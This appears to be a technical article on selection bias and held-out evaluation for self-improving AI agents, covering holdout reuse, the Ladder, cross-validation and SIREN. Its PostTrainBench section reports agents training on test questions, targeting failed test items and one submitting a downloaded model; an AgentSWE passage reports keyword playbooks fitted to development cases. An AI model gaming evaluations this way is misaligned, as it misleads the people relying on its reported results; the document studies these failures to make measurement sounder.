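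The same applies to stopping a run when its held-out curve starts to fall. A team that wants to stop early, or ship the best checkpoint, needs one set of tasks for drawing the curve and another for the final score. Repeated use also makes a held-out set less reliable, though more gradually, as researchers adapt their methods to earlier results on it.

### Does holding out tasks waste data?

Each instance the company holds out is one it can't use to train the agent or choose a checkpoint. The table shows the options between the two plans compared earlier for the company's 250 non-training instances, under the same assumptions.

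| Selection instances | Held-out instances | Winner's real lead over the average checkpoint | Standard error of held-out score | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 3.6 points | 3.5 points | 1,200 |
| 100 | 150 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2,150 |
| 150 | 100 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 3,100 |
| 200 | 50 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 4,050 |
| 250 | 0 | 5.0 | no held-out score | 5,000 |

The objection is right that holding out tasks lowers the agent's real performance, but most of the benefit of selection comes from the first hundred or so instances. Holding out 100 of the 250 lowers performance by about 0.4 points, while the company's original plan of holding out 200 lowers it by 1.4. A company that cares more about the agent than about a precise score should hold out fewer instances, but it has little reason to hold out none.

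Developers can also recover some of the data for training. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI agents build predictive models from scientific data. Each agent gets a research split, and the researchers hold back an evaluation split. Once the agent has chosen a model and a training procedure, the researchers retrain the model where necessary on the whole research split, including data used for validation, and test it on the evaluation split. This works well when training is quick and repeatable. But retraining in a long reinforcement learning run produces different checkpoints, and the new checkpoint 14 may be much better or worse than the old one.

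Another option is to generate the selection set. *PragReST* (2026) trains language models to understand what people imply without saying it. To choose checkpoints, it had a model generate new questions, discarded any that also appeared in the training data, and graded every checkpoint on the same remaining questions. This left all four of its benchmarks free for testing. The generated questions may be easier or odder than real ones, but they are still usable for selection if they rank the checkpoints in roughly the right order.

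New tasks may also arrive on their own. The company's customers will report more faults next month, and faults first found after training ended make a good held-out set. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* collected its test images from material available from 2026 onwards.

The objection is strongest when tasks are few and new ones are hard to get. On 27 forum tasks, a held-out score near 50% has a standard error of almost 10 points, and splitting the tasks in half would increase that error. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* uses repeated half-splits, which are one way to cope because every question can be used for both choosing and scoring, though never in the same split. The selection procedure may pick different checkpoints in different splits, so the average score describes the procedure and doesn't directly measure the checkpoint the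 developer ships.

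## The case for reusing the same tasks with a statistical correction

The one-shot protocol is inefficient because it uses 200 faults to test one checkpoint once. It also assumes that the engineers will never look at those faults again, but few engineers manage to avoid this. The alternative is to accept that developers will reuse their tasks, and either limit what they learn from each test or correct the score for the choices they made.

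### How a held-out set wears out

Suppose the software company publishes its 56% score and then trains a second agent with a new learning rate. It scores 53% on the same 200 faults, so the engineers drop that learning rate. A third agent, with a revised harness, scores 58%, and they keep it. None of the agents trained on the held-out faults, but the third agent's design depends on them because the engineers learned from both earlier runs, including the rejected one, which showed them what not to try.

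In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate a score. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random variables each, labelled them by coin flips, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

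A statistical correction can bound the risk from reusing tasks by counting the sequences of answers an analyst could have received. Suppose a test has a 0.1% chance of being badly wrong about any agent fixed in advance. If the engineers have already received five yes-or-no answers from the same tasks, there are 32 possible sequences, and the chance of a bad error about the next agent is at most 32 × 0.1%, or 3.2%. If they received five exact scores out of 200 instead, there are over 300 billion possible sequences, so the bound exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

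AI agents can quickly overfit a validation set when pushed to score well on it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave Claude-based research agents access to validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that studies of real benchmarks have often found less overfitting from reusing tasks than worst-case theory predicts. The worst case requires someone to exploit small differences in score, but most developers only ask whether the latest version is clearly better.

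### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. In the company's terms, it works like this:

1. The engineers submit an agent with its score on other data. The original method uses the training set, but the proof allows any other estimate, so they could submit the selection score.
2. The program runs the agent on the held-out faults and compares the two scores.
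3. If the gap is below a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the score the engineers submitted. It adds random noise to the threshold, so a gap near 4 points could fall on either side.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

For checkpoint 14, which scored 62% on the selection set and 56% on the held-out faults, the program would probably return a score near 56% and deduct from the budget. For an agent that scored 58% and 56%, it would return 58%, and the engineers would learn only that the two scores were close. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here, the noise limits how much any single fault can influence the answers.

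Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the coin-flip experiment. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the variables a weak but real link to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of large gaps grows more slowly than the square of that size.

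However, the theorem's formula requires about 55 million held-out instances to answer 100 questions to within 5 points with 95% probability and a budget of ten large gaps. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and don't intend the proof's constants for direct use. With 200 faults, the company could copy the design but would have no useful guarantee.

Other methods reveal even less. The method in *The Generic Holdout* (2018) returns only yes or no, and REUSE, proposed in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, returns only the decision to accept or reject a change.

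### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) study competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They describe an attack in which a participant submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By a normal approximation, 500 random submissions on 4,000 hidden labels would produce a combined entry that appears to be about 58% accurate but would be right only half the time on new examples.

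The Ladder makes this much harder by releasing fewer scores:

1. It scores each submission on the hidden labels.
2. If the submission beats the participant's best score so far by more than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

With a margin of 5 points, the published score can rise at most about 20 times no matter how many entries a participant submits, which keeps the number of possible histories small. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n hidden labels, the largest error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error grows like √(k/n) under the attack.

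The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so a participant may never learn how good a rejected entry was. The bound also requires roughly 35,000 hidden examples to keep the error within 10 points after 100 submissions with 95% probability. Participants with several accounts weaken the guarantee further, since *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams within one company, each testing on the same faults, would have the same effect.

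Blum and Hardt also give a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one. If two agents get different results on one fault in eight, that margin is 2.5 points on 200 faults. Like any keep-if-better rule, this version would still let some lucky agents through. An agent no better than the first champion would pass 16% of the time, and its measured lead when it passed would average about 3.8 points.

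Blum and Hardt tested this version on 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle. The rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. There had been little overfitting to prevent, which they suggest is common because people who only check whether a new entry is well above their previous best already behave like the Ladder.

### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

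Repeated half-splits are the method used to check the self-report adapters. For example, suppose a developer has two checkpoints and splits 100 faults at random into two halves.

| Repairs | Half 1 (50 faults) | Half 2 (50 faults) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 31 | 25 | 56 |
| Checkpoint B | 27 | 30 | 57 |

If the developer chooses between A and B on all 100 faults, they keep B and publish 57%. Scores chosen this way are slightly too high on average. The developer can instead choose on one half of the faults and score the choice on the other half, then swap the halves. Choosing on half 1 picks A, which repairs 25 of the 50 faults in half 2. Choosing on half 2 picks B, which repairs 27 of the 50 in half 1. The combined score is 52%.

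This estimate is lower than either checkpoint's overall score. That happens whenever the two halves pick different winners, because each winner is scored on the half where the other checkpoint did better. When both halves pick the same winner, the estimate equals that checkpoint's overall score, which is a little too high. Over many data sets, the two errors cancel. Averaging over many splits removes the luck of any one split, but 100 faults are still less informative than 200.

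*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) estimates the bias directly and subtracts it. The estimate is the average amount by which the overall winner falls short of the winner on each part of the data. In the example, B trails A by 4 repairs, or 8 percentage points, on half 1 and wins on half 2. The average shortfall is therefore 4 points, and the corrected score is 53%. In the paper's own example, the correction raises an error rate from 4.7% to 7.4%.

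Nested cross-validation extends the idea to training. The developer splits half 1 into two quarters, trains an agent with each candidate setting on one quarter and scores it on the other, then swaps the quarters. The developer then uses the best setting to train a new agent on all of half 1, scores that agent on half 2, and repeats the process with the halves swapped. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes this as cross-validating the complete tuning procedure. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites a 2006 study by Varma and Simon that found the resulting estimate almost unbiased.

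With 20 candidate settings, even this small version takes 82 training runs, more than most agent developers could manage. Choosing among saved checkpoints takes much less compute because it needs no retraining. The nested version may also be unnecessary if the developer wants only a ranking. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compared 12 learning algorithms on 115 data sets. Ordinary cross-validation generally picked an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation picked, as long as the algorithms had few settings to tune.

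Splitting the tasks can't undo adaptation that happened before the split. Dwork and colleagues note that neither cross-validation nor resampling would have fixed their coin-flip example if the analyst had chosen variables and tested the classifier on the same data. Similarly, if an engineer rewrites a harness after reading its failures on all 100 faults, the new harness is already adapted to both halves.

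### One agent or the procedure that chose it

The 52% in the example is the result for the procedure of choosing the better of these two checkpoints on 50 faults, not for checkpoint A or B itself. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes the same point about nested cross-validation.

The difference between a selection rule's expected success rate and the success rate of the agent it picks can matter. If a rule picks an agent with a 70% success rate nine times out of ten and one with a 50% success rate otherwise, the rule's expected success rate is 68%, but every customer receives an agent that succeeds either 70% or 50% of the time.

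| What the score describes | What stays fixed | What would change in a repeat | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent | The test tasks | A customer |
| A shortlist and a selection rule | The candidates and the rule | The tasks, and so possibly the choice | A developer who will choose again from the same candidates |
| A whole training or tuning method | The method and its budget | The candidates, the tasks and the choice | A researcher comparing methods |

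### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a correction called SIREN for the second of these quantities. They apply it after running a tuner, a program that automatically searches for better prompts. Their candidates are prompts or other configurations of one language model, but they could equally be checkpoints or harnesses.

The tuner's best candidates form a shortlist, which the researchers freeze. They then take a pool of questions that the tuner hasn't used and do the following:

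1. They split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
2. They calculate each candidate's score on the scoring part.
3. They turn those scores into weights with the softmax function, which gives candidate k the weight exp(s_k/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ). Here s_k is its score, from 0 to 1, and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour the leader.
4. They multiply each weight by that candidate's score on the held-out part and add up the results.
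5. They repeat this for ten splits and average the ten totals.

The weighted total is the expected result of deploying one candidate drawn at random, with those weights as the probabilities. SIREN's target is the average result of this rule for the frozen shortlist over new draws of the question pool, with the number and sizes of the splits kept the same. It doesn't cover a new run of the tuner.

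To calculate a confidence interval, the researchers work out how much each question contributed to the estimate. A question contributes directly when it is in a held-out part, and indirectly, by shifting the weights, when it is in a scoring part. The program then multiplies each question's contribution, measured from the average, by a random number from a normal distribution and adds up the results. It does this 2,000 times, and the spread of the totals gives the interval. Each question gets the same random number for every model and tuning budget, so comparisons account for some questions being harder for all of them. This bootstrap requires no new answers from the models.

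SIREN uses softmax weights because picking only the top scorer makes the choice jump between candidates when they are nearly tied. In simulations with two candidates, intervals based on the top scorer should have contained their target 95% of the time, but at worst did so only 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

Another simulation shows that the splitting works. Zhang and colleagues gave every candidate the same true success rate and tested them on 500 questions. The winning score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50, while SIREN's bias stayed below half a point. When one system had 50 candidates and an equally good rival had three, comparing their winning scores favoured the system with 50 in 94% of cases.

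### What changed on real questions

Zhang and colleagues then used two tuners, random search and DSPy (a library for optimizing prompts), on 11 open models with four tuning budgets. The questions came from the mathematics and law sections of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The tuners used 100 questions per subject to produce shortlists of ten or six prompts, and each evaluation pool had more than 1,100 other questions.

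The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between each of three kinds of score and a reference value. The "split winner" score is calculated by choosing the top scorer on half the pool, testing it on the other half, and averaging the results over ten splits.

| Subject and tuner | Winning score | Split winner | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
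| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN appears far more accurate partly because the reference is its own softmax rule, calculated on the same answers with 100,000 splits instead of ten. The other two scores assume that the developer deploys the top scorer, so some of their "error" is a difference in what they measure.

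That difference is large because the experiments set τ to 1. If two candidates score 62% and 54%, their weights are 52% and 48%, so the better one counts only slightly more. The rule gives 56.3% for checkpoints A and B, almost exactly their plain average. A τ of 0.01 would put nearly all the weight on the higher-scoring candidate, but the intervals might become too narrow when scores are nearly tied, as they did for hard selection.

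Individual results from the mathematics test show the consequences:

| Model, tuner and budget | Default prompt | Winning score | Split winner | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, random search, 500,000 tokens | 32.5% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 21.3% |
| Yi-1.5, DSPy, 1.5 million tokens | 19.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| GLM-4, DSPy, 1.5 million tokens | 25.5% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the top prompt did almost as well on held-out questions as on the full test. SIREN's 21.3% is low because the shortlist also contained much worse prompts. That figure would badly mislead a company that planned to deploy the top prompt.

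In the other two rows, the conclusion about tuning changed. Tuning seems to have helped Yi-1.5 according to the winning score, but to have done slight harm according to SIREN. The split winner also beat the default, so the top prompt may well be an improvement even though a random draw from the shortlist isn't. For GLM-4, the winning score is 0.2 points above the default and SIREN's is 0.2 points below. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so neither is good evidence of a change.

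SIREN matched the reference on whether tuning had helped in 167 of the 176 combinations, compared with 109 for the winning score. Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, comparing each method with its own target on fresh data. The average error was then 0.22 points for the winning score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 cases. Luck had little effect on the winning score because there were ten or fewer candidates and over 1,000 questions.

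SIREN would be more useful to the software company, which has fewer tasks, but the company would still need separate ones. The engineers could use the 50 selection faults to shortlist a few checkpoints, then use the other 200 both to choose one and to estimate its result. If they had already used all 250 to shape the candidates, SIREN's assumptions would fail. They would also need a low temperature if they meant to ship the top scorer, and the score would still describe the selection rule.

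### PostTrainBench: agents that can query the test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can train other models. Each agent received a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and medical advice.

The agents could use a supplied script to score candidates on the target benchmark as often as time allowed, and they were told that the final evaluation would use the same benchmark. Rank and colleagues call the final test set held-out, but they describe no separate set for selection. Their rules barred the agents only from training on the test data, so an agent could look at the test questions and use them to compare versions.

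A log published with the paper shows this happening. Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to write short programs for the HumanEval benchmark. Claude tested one version on 150 problems, most of the benchmark, and it scored 28.7%. After more training, a new version scored 37.3% on 150 problems, and Claude submitted it. The paper reports 37.3% as the run's result.

Luck can't explain the largest gains, such as those on a test of calling software functions, where models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9%, up from 1.5%. Smaller differences between agents are harder to interpret because the agents made different numbers of attempts. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. Without held-out questions, we can't tell how much the extra attempts inflated Opus 4.6's scores.

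Some agents also broke the rule against training on test data. Another AI agent inspected the code from each run, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. An audit of newly added agents produced 23 contamination flags across five agents, including 12 from 84 runs by Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times in its training data. Kimi K2.5 once gave up on training and submitted a finished model it had downloaded.

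Other breaches were closer to the gradual overfitting that the reusable holdout and the Ladder address. Opus 4.6 studied which numbered questions its model had failed and generated training data aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for the medical benchmark and wrote training examples to match them. Rank and colleagues counted both as contamination, although neither agent had simply copied the questions. SIREN couldn't correct the resulting scores, because later versions of the model had adapted to the whole benchmark before any split.

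A script that reported only whether a version had clearly improved would have given the agents less information, but the benchmarks are public, so the agents could still have downloaded the questions. To measure how well the trained models handle new problems, the organizers would need questions that the agents couldn't find during the run.

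## How much selection inflates gains in self-improving agents

Selection bias should be worst in a loop that rewrites an agent, tests the result and keeps the better version, because such loops usually score dozens of candidates on the same small selection set. Several studies from 2026 used held-out evaluations to measure how much this bias inflates scores.

### A model that rewrites its own instructions

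Hu and Tang did this with language models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run begins with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." It then repeats four steps for 20 generations:

1. The model reads the champion instruction, a description of the task and four of its own mistakes.
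2. It writes four new instructions.
3. A program scores all four on the selection set.
4. The best of the four becomes the champion if it beats the old one on those items.

The loop uses the same selection set throughout, so by the end it has compared about 80 candidates on it. Hu and Tang held out another 600 items per task and used them only to measure how good the instructions really were.

In some early runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, including those the loop rejected. The first rewrite often helped, and on TREC at least three quarters of the first-generation candidates beat the starting sentence. In later generations, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the champion, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 13.5 points. The loop therefore has to find a few improvements among many harmful proposals,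 and 16 items are not enough to do that well. When Hu and Tang picked each generation's best candidate on 16 items, only 1 to 51% of its lead over the generation's average was real.

### Final scores against 600 held-out items

Hu and Tang then wrote down their design and five hypotheses before starting a second, larger set of runs, with new held-out items and eight runs per condition. The mistakes the model read came from a separate pool of 256 items, so a larger selection set made the scores more accurate without showing the model more of its failures. The table gives results, in percentage points, for loops that accept any measured improvement.

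| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 selection items | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

With 16 selection items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points above. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77. The software company's set of 50 faults is closest in size to the middle condition, where the inflation was 5 to 12 points.

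Banking77 shows how misleading a loop's log can be. With 16 items, selection scores rose by 12.5 points on average over the run, while held-out accuracy fell slightly. In three early runs, held-out accuracy had fallen by 5.4 points, but the planned runs did not reproduce a drop that large, so on this task the loop mostly wasted effort rather than doing harm.

More selection items also produced better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points. Testing candidates more accurately helps only if the model proposes some instructions that are better than the current ones.

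### Two prompt optimizers

The validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2, two existing programs for improving prompts, have the same problem. GEPA reads failures on small batches of training items, rewrites the instruction, and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and then searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with a newer 4-billion-parameter model doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. The table compares the gain on the validation items used for selection with the gain on 600 held-out items.

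| Optimizer and task | 16 validation items: measured gain | Held-out gain | 256 validation items: measured gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's measured gain on TREC was 26.5 points too high, so users shouldn't quote the validation score that the program optimizes. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this error doesn't cast doubt on them.

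GEPA's real gains were about as large with 16 validation items as with 256. Every GEPA run had the same budget of 2,250 scored answers, so smaller validations left more for search. GEPA built up a pool of 91 programs with 16 items, but only 9 with 256. The extra search made up for the poorer selection. A small selection set can therefore be sensible for improving a prompt even when its scores are useless as a published result. MIPROv2 had practically the same instructions to choose from in both conditions, so the larger set didn't limit its search. That set doubled the real gain on TREC but took sixteen times as much evaluation.

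### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most proposals are harmful, accepting every measured improvement seems too lenient. Hu and Tang's model gives the best rule for a single decision when the measurement errors are independent, which is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds

τ = −μ × e² / s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e is the standard error of the measured gain. In pilot runs of the 1.5B model on TREC, rewrites after the first generation had a μ of −9.4 points and an s of 7.1. With an e of 8 points, which is plausible for 16 items, the threshold is about 12 points. A rewrite would have to answer two more of the 16 items correctly than the champion.

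They compared greedy acceptance, which keeps any measured improvement, with three stricter rules:

- *Pilot gate*: estimate each candidate's true gain from its score and the pilot runs, and accept the best one only if its estimated and measured gains are both positive.
- *Select-then-confirm*: choose the best candidate on half of the items, and accept it only if it also beats the champion on the other half.
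- *Significance test*: count the items that only one of the two versions gets right, and accept the candidate only if chance would produce such a lead less than 5% of the time.

The table shows the final held-out gain with 16 selection items, minus the gain from greedy acceptance.

| Model and task | Pilot gate | Select-then-confirm | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | −1.3 | +2.1 | −7.4 |
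| 7B, TREC | −2.5 | −6.4 | −12.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | +1.1 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −5.7 | −0.4 | −1.5 |

None of the rules reliably improved a whole run. Averaged over the four settings, the pilot gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1, so a large benefit is unlikely. The significance test accepted two changes in eight runs on TREC with the 1.5B model, which blocked harmful changes but also most of the available improvement.

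The pilot gate had looked better in isolated decisions, each made on newly drawn items. With 16 items, it beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. It accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, and more than half of the changes it accepted were harmful. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing a selection set already makes greedy acceptance stricter, because a champion with a lucky score is harder to beat.

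They also tried the sequential test that *PACE* (2026) proposes for deciding when a self-improving agent should accept a change. With only 16 items, the test hardly ever accepts a change, because the new version must beat the champion on at least eight more items than it loses.

Strict acceptance rules can also discard good versions of agents. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the acceptance decisions from 16 runs that had evolved agent harnesses, using a stricter rule that required higher average success and almost no regression compared with the current version. In 15 of the 16 runs, the original rules had kept the candidate that later tested best, while the stricter rule kept it in 6. Part of this difference arises because the original rules kept more candidates and so were more likely to include the best one.

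The selection score is still unsafe to publish under a stricter rule. On GSM8K with 16 items, the pilot gate's final score was 22 points too high, slightly more than under greedy acceptance.

### Checking the gain on 64 new items

Developers can keep the acceptance rule unchanged and measure the result separately. Hu and Tang tested this by scoring both the starting instruction and the champion after 19 generations on items not used in selection. With 64 such items, this audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. The table compares the audit with other estimates of the gain. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random error.

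| Estimate of the gain | Bias, 16 selection items | Typical error | Bias, 256 selection items | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection scores | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Selection scores, corrected for reliability | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 items | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 items | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

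The 64-item audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, but that error was still nearly as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points. A single audit of this size was therefore enough to detect a false gain of 20 points but not to distinguish a 3-point improvement from none, which Hu and Tang estimate would take a few hundred items.

Correcting the selection scores by their estimated reliability needs no new items and removed nearly all of the bias on average. In individual settings, the correction was still off by up to 8.5 points. It was too large on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too small on Banking77 and GSM8K.

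A small held-out set gives an unbiased estimate, but not necessarily an accurate one. For loops with 256 selection items, the biased selection scores were closer to the truth than the 64-item audit scores. The same trade-off favoured the company's plan to use all 250 of its instances for selection.

### From single answers to agents

In these tasks, the models gave a single answer to each item, and a program compared it with a fixed key. None of the tasks involved an agent. Hu and Tang expect that, if the real differences between candidates are the same, the bias will be larger for agents, because an agent can get different results on repeated attempts at the same instance. They also cite *On the fragility of self-improving agents* (2026), which documents gains that were fragile or did not replicate, and *Phantom gains* (2026), which found that measured gains from self-training can be artefacts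 of the evaluation. Experiments on agents are expensive, so they tend to have fewer runs and smaller test sets, which makes their estimates less precise.

*Scale and Selection*, the study of robot agents, ran four 30-round campaigns with different numbers of training cases, each a task with a fixed starting position. The held-out evaluation used ten other tasks with ten starting positions each. The original harness succeeded in 51% of held-out attempts but in only 20 to 41% of the training cases, so comparing final scores on the two sets would be misleading. The gains over the original harness are more comparable.

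| Training cases per round | Gain on training cases | Held-out gain | Difference | Changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +20 points | −4 points | 24 points | 1 |
| 10 | +40 | +3 | 37 | 3 |
| 20 | +15 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 100 | +19 | +16 | 3 | 8 |

The campaign with 10 cases had the largest training gain and almost no held-out gain. Luck could explain much of that gap. If 30 harnesses were no better than the original and had independent errors, their best score would be about 30 points too high on 10 cases and about 10 points too high on 100, by the formula κ(K) × e. The individual errors are smaller when every harness is tested on the same cases, but on 10 cases a single lucky attempt still adds 10 points.

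The held-out gains are uncertain too. A score near 50% on 100 attempts has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 7. The three small held-out gains are therefore consistent with no change, while the 16-point gain is more than two standard errors from zero. Four other harnesses from the 100-case campaign also scored at least as well as the original, which makes a real improvement more likely, but the study ran only one campaign of each size.

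The larger training set made each acceptance decision more reliable and gave the coding agent that proposed the changes more failures to learn from. Hu and Tang kept these two effects apart with their separate pool of mistakes, but we can't tell from the robot study how much each contributed.

The robot study also ran loops that accepted every change. With 20 cases, training success fell from 40% to 15%. With 100, it fell from 42% to a low of 34% and ended at 38%. The final versions weren't chosen by score, so selection can't have inflated these results. The decline suggests that many proposed harness changes are harmful, as most of the instruction rewrites were.

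### Luck and specialization in agents built by other agents

In most of these experiments, a gap between selection and held-out gains can arise because the winner was lucky or because the loop fitted the agent to the particular cases it saw. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of both in *AgentSWE*, a study of how well coding agents can build and improve other agents.

Five of the benchmark's tasks start from a working agent. A coding agent revises it over up to five scored rounds, using 10 to 50 development cases. The version with the highest development score is selected, and both it and the original are then run on held-out cases from the same pool. Five coding agents attempted each task, for a total of 25 runs.

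On average, the selected versions gained 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out cases. Nine runs combined a development gain with a held-out loss. Treating the 25 runs as independent, the average held-out gain has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the data don't show that the coding agents improved anything on average. The result varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Development / held-out cases | Original agent's held-out scores across runs | Average held-out gain |
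|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 50 / 100 | 4 to 29 | +16.0 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 10 / 25 | 0 to 16 | +4.0 |
| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | 10 / 40 | 2.5 to 35 | +1.5 |
| τ³ (customer service) | 20 / 40 | 42.5 to 52.5 | −5.5 |
| PinchBench (office work) | 20 / 40 | 21 to 68 | −7.0 |

The third column shows how noisy these evaluations are. The same unmodified agent scored between 21 and 68 on the same 40 PinchBench cases. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide range over 40 independent attempts, so conditions probably differed between evaluation sessions. Most individual gains and losses are therefore weak evidence. Only five of the 25 runs differed significantly from the original agent, and three of those were gains on BrowseComp.

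The choice between the leading versions was often close to arbitrary. In 19 runs, the chosen round led the runner-up by at most one solved development case, and eight of those runs were ties. On a set of ten cases, one case is worth 10 points.

The team found that 14 of the 25 selected agents had code specialized for the kinds of task in the development cases. On PinchBench, a coding agent that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a separate playbook for each visible task type and had the agent being improved pick one by keyword. The development score rose by 59.4 points, while the held-out score fell by 15.1. Picking the best of five equally good versions on 20 cases would add at most about 13 points on average, so luck can't explain most of that rise. Specialization was the main cause of failure in four runs, which accounted for 56 of the 125 held-out cases where a selected agent did worse than the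 original.

Wang, Qian and colleagues conclude that both causes contributed, but they don't divide the 11-point gap between them. The division matters little for a published score, since a held-out evaluation removes both. It matters more to a developer deciding what to fix, because testing each version more often on the same cases would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't fix the playbooks.

### Harness evolution against simply trying again

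A loop also uses many attempts, and a developer could spend those attempts directly on the tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents solve in a computer terminal. They gave every method a budget of five rounds or attempts per task and averaged the results over three models:

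- *Parallel sampling* makes five separate attempts and picks one.
- *Sequential refinement* makes each attempt after reviewing the one before.
- *Harness evolution* revises one harness for all the tasks.
- *Harness scaling* revises a separate harness for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the agents had no access to the tests that grade the tasks and had to judge their own work. In the other, the methods could use those tests both for feedback and for choosing which attempt or harness to keep.

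| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, any of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
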